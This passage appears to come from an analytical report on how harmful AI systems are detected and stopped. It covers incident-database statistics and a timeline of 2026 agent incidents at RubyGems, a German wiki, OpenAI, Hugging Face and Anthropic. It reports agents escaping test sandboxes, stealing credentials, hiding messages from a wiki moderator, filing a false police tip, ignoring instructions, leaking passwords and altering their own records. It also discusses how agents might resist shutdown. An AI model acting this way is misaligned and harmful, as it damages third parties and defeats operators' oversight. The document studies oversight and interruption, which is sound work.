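Outside controls also reduce the incentive to resist. In the hotel-booking example, if an agent has a 20% chance of preventing a halt, trying is worth up to four bookings. If a better control cuts that chance to 1%, trying is worth at most a fifth of a booking, and the agent does better to continue its work. An agent that prefers to keep running may therefore behave like one that doesn't mind being halted.

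Whether an agent can prevent its own shutdown depends on the agent as well as the shutdown control. A more capable agent may find a weakness that its developers missed, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. Some agents also have legitimate access to the control. A company that uses an agent to manage its servers may have given it permission to change the program that would halt it, or to create new credentials after staff revoke the old ones. The company should keep the shutdown control on a separate system where the agent has no account, and check that none of the agent's other permissions let it reach that system.

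A shutdown control that the agent cannot tamper with still works only if someone uses it. The agent may supply the reports that operators use to decide whether to stop it, or persuade them that an alarm is false. Operators may also find the agent too useful to shut down, which is the loophole Carey and Everitt describe. A company can make the decision harder to influence by giving it to someone who does not work with the agent and who sees records the agent cannot edit. For the fastest harms, the company can set a fixed limit that halts the agent automatically, without waiting for a person whom the agent could persuade.

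## What the incidents so far show

Limits that halt a system automatically have so far stopped very few harmful AI systems. Perez analysed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms and near misses, and found that a built-in technical stop had worked in only 32 of 1,213 incidents. Companies, regulators, courts and hosting platforms stopped the system in another 209. In the remaining 972, about 80%, the system kept running or the harm ran its course.

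### Perez's count of stops

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code 1,400 incidents. He excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez fixed the questions before the coding began. He fixed the rules for settling disagreements after looking at the disagreements in a sample of 200, but before applying the rules to the whole set.

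In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because it did not interrupt the harm. That is the right test for interruption, and it is much harder to pass than a test of whether a company eventually withdrew its product.

When nobody stopped a system, Perez recorded whether a usable stop had existed. If one was possible but missing, he also recorded what was lacking, legal authority or technology. For economic, societal and informational harms, authority was missing in 83% to 92% of these cases. US courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors. Suspending it required no new technology, but no institution was responsible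 for doing so. For physical harms, technology was missing in 80% of cases. For example, nobody had yet built hazard detection good enough to stop the mall robot in time.

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, which includes driverless cars. He finds that agentic systems usually lack the technology for a stop. His figures also reveal a larger problem:

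| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not agentic** | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| **Assists a human decision** | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| **Agentic** | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

*Perez reports the number of incidents and the last two columns. The other counts follow from his percentages and totals.*

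Nobody stopped the system in 82 of the 120 agentic incidents. The technology to stop it was missing in 30 of those 82, but in 47 someone had a switch or a legal power and did not use it. A better off-switch would not have helped in those 47 cases, because people either did not notice the harm or did not decide to act.

People stopped 32% of the agentic systems but only 18% of the non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that many of the agentic systems are vehicles and robots. People can see a car misbehave, and a regulator can suspend its permit. If that is the reason, the higher rate may not apply to software agents. Of the 30 agentic cases where technology was missing, only six involved software agents.

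The database is a poor guide to how often people succeed in stopping harm, because harm that is stopped early rarely makes the news. Suppose operators stop half of 2,000 harmful episodes early, and the press reports 20% of those and 80% of the rest. The database would then contain 200 episodes that operators stopped early and 800 that they didn't, which would suggest that they failed to stop 80% of episodes early when the true figure was 50%.

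Some of the coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They were even less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority, although no technology can reliably screen for them in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that technical limit would find far fewer cases of missing legal authority.

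Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but he counts a stop as possible if someone could have built the technology for it. For example, he counts a stop as possible in a fatal 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, though no system then available could have intervened. The coding does not record how fast each harm grew or how long a response would have taken, so it cannot show how often people could have met the timing condition.

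### The agent incidents of 2026

Perez used a database edition from May 2026, before most of that year's agent incidents became known. Investigators have since dated several of them precisely enough to measure the delays.

In May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traces the agents to OpenAI, partly because hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. The agents were using the site to fetch public information, mostly from British local councils.

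Later that month, agents began using DSEWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they were trading answers to a timed test. The software developer Simon Willison has published a timeline of the episode.

In late June and again in July, agents took over an internal OpenAI server that supplied software to test machines. The second time, they also broke into Hugging Face. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds those from Hugging Face's timeline.

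The earliest incidents took place at Anthropic, but the company found them last. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

| Case | Effects began | First to notice | Halted | Developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's tests** | April | Anthropic, 23–24 July (12 to 16 weeks) | Each attack had ended before Anthropic found it | 24 July |
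| **RubyGems** | 5 May | RubyGems, by 12 May (7 days) | RubyGems, by 13 May (8 days) | By 11 September (at most 129 days) |
| **German wiki** | 24 May | A moderator, 2 June (9 days) | Probably OpenAI, 22 June (29 days) | Probably by 22 June |
| **OpenAI's server, first takeover** | 26 June | OpenAI, 27 June (1 day) | OpenAI, 5 July (9 days) | 27 June |
| **OpenAI's server, second round** | 8 July | OpenAI, 19 July (11 days) | OpenAI, from 19 July (11 days) | 19 July |
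| **Hugging Face's systems** | 11 July | Hugging Face, apparently 11 July | Hugging Face, 13 July (2 days) | 20 July (9 days) |

*The numbers in brackets count from the day the effects began. For Anthropic, they count from the earliest incident, which the company dates only to April.*

### Who noticed first

In the RubyGems, wiki and Hugging Face incidents, outsiders were the first to notice. The agents were acting conspicuously on sites that other people maintained. Those people knew nothing about the agents' reasoning or instructions, but they could see packages, edits and intrusions that should not have been there.

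Victims are much less reliable at noticing quiet attacks. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Even RubyGems noticed only part of what was happening to it. The flood was a nuisance that staff dealt with within about a day. They did not notice that the agents were also making a more dangerous attempt to steal users' access keys, through a flaw that nobody at RubyGems knew about. Someone found the flaw independently and fixed it more than two months later. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents obtained any keys.

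Anthropic could have found its own incidents much sooner. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review and had identified all three incidents by the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so Anthropic needed to search every run.

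A company that cannot search everything can start where trouble is likely. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A monitor that prioritized long attempts at unsolved tasks would therefore have caught most of the early signs while reading a small part of the record.

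### The stop that staff thought unnecessary

On 27 June, the day after agents first took over the server, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The failure set off a second alert, and this time staff found that the agents had gained administrator privileges. Staff took the server offline on 5 July, eight days after they first noticed the agents' activity and nine days after it began.

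OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack things, so staff may well have taken the alert for a noisy version of normal behaviour, as the operators at La Porte did with their pressure alarms. But if Willison is right that OpenAI shut down the agents on the wiki on 22 June, someone at the company already knew, five days before giving that advice, that its agents were misusing shared websites to communicate.

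OpenAI's decision to restart its tests was at least as important as its decision to stop them, and an earlier stop might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, rebuilt the server, removed a shared password and blocked the routes the agents had used. It restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July and inside Hugging Face three days later. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and made the same repairs, the agents might have got out sooner.

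OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who may pause or end an activity, and who may approve a restart.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The best measurement of a developer's response time comes from the events of 19 July. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. With the thresholds of 10 and 10,000 machines used earlier, that response would be fast enough only if the harm took at least about 34 minutes to double.

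In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine outside their test environment and created an administrator account. An agent solved the task it had been set at 17:34, and the halt began three minutes later.

OpenAI had more to do after stopping the runs. It deleted the administrator account about eight hours after an agent created it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The first and last halts were ten days apart, even though OpenAI controlled the computers.

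On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator passes for the server. On 19 July, some of the agents, running on a different model, found material from that theft in the server's storage and used it to regain control. The operator therefore has to stop the agents and also remove what they leave behind, because another agent may find it.

Hugging Face acted more quickly on what it knew, but the agents moved faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a newspaper report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or roughly one every 20 seconds. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A two-day response would have been almost four times too slow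 to prevent that access.

The wiki's moderator was the first person to notice the agents but had no effective way to stop them. The moderator began deleting their pages on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute. On 19 June, they worked out that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption among his 1,213 incidents, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer. The wiki agents, which were protecting their messages rather than themselves, are a third case.

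### Months before anyone knew whose agents they were

RubyGems could protect itself without knowing who was attacking. It closed registration for four days, which also kept out genuine new users. But it could not stop the agents at their source, and they came back with five more packages in late May and 83 in June.

If OpenAI had traced the flood when it happened, it would have had about two months to tighten its controls before the break-in at Hugging Face. Instead, outsiders linked the flood to OpenAI in September, after studying the similar activity on the German wiki. According to CNA (2026), OpenAI confirmed the link on 11 September and said its agents had used RubyGems for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information.

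That description fits the purpose of most of the packages but omits the attempt to steal users' keys. OpenAI also disputes that its agents hacked the wiki, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. It has a better case there because anyone may edit a wiki, although a moderator had clearly tried to remove the agents' pages.

Willison (2026) discusses the investigation *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* in a post of the same title and sees two possibilities. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the investigators' understanding that OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible. The first possibility is more worrying for interruption, because a company can stop its agents without disclosing an attack but has no reason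 to stop them if it doesn't know the attack happened.

Outsiders kept finding cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that new data linked OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. OpenAI had acknowledged that agents targeted other sites during the Hugging Face incident, but had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes another case that became public the same month, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research.

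Such delays are common. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm their operators did not intend, between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. By the same measure, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack after 12 days, while the public learned who was behind the RubyGems flood after 129 days. The true median is probably longer, because the list omits incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

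Developers disclose incidents after discovering them, so these figures overstate how long they take to notice. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its incidents six days after identifying them. But the delay before disclosure also matters, because other companies and the makers of vulnerable software can act only on incidents they have heard about. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to discover its own three incidents within the week.

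### Why the damage stayed small

Nobody has reported deaths or huge losses from any of these cases. This is not strong evidence for interruption, because in most of the cases the agents could have done far more harm before anyone intervened.

The agents at Hugging Face wanted material that would help them with their test. To get it, they obtained administrator-level access, credentials for production databases and the company's internal messaging system. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They had this level of access by early on 12 July, and Hugging Face did not cut them off until the next day. Cutting them off limited how much they copied, but an attacker who wanted to destroy data could already have done enormous damage in a few steps.

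The agents at RubyGems and the wiki were also looking for public documents and test answers. In Anthropic's tests, the models were trying to find a hidden piece of text, as the exercise had asked. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but continued. An internal research model recognised that a different target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic did not intervene in either case.

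One automatic stop clearly limited the harm. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. At that rate, about 720 computers would have run it in the two days that Hugging Face needed. But removing the package did not undo the harm already done. Mythos had taken credentials from one of the 15 computers, a security company's scanner, and used them to get further into that company's systems.

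Both developers argue that the incidents exaggerate the danger from their products. They had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

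These are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agent, but they are less reassuring about interruption. Developers remove safeguards when they test their newest and least understood models, so that is when they most need to be able to notice and stop a problem. Anthropic says that checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have revealed the problem sooner. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked when the company could have halted each incident and what it would have needed to do so, which is the most important question here.

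Outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of its response. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with METR staff, covers 26 June to 13 July and focuses on what the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Both periods end six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act, so no independent investigator has examined the five and a half hours on 19 July.

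### Cases disclosed since October

More recent cases involve less hacking, which may make them harder to notice. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A security monitor that looks for intrusions would probably not flag an agent filling in a form. Halting the agent after it sent the tip would not withdraw the tip, so someone would have to tell the police that it was false.

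Another case lasted three weeks at an ordinary company. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes, and the assistant followed the project's instructions to get one access token from a file that also held production passwords. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* reports that the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions. The account comes from NordLayer, which has an interest in the story because its monitoring product observed the sessions.

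The assistant eventually pointed out the leak and recommended replacing the passwords, but operators would be unwise to rely on such disclosures. The UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which an agent tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. KRDO reports that when someone challenged the agent, it altered its earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. Anthropic replied that the institute had tested its models under deliberately permissive conditions, without the usual safeguards or specific limits on internet use. Those conditions may explain why the agent contacted people, but they explain less well why it changed records that an operator would need to decide whether to stop it.
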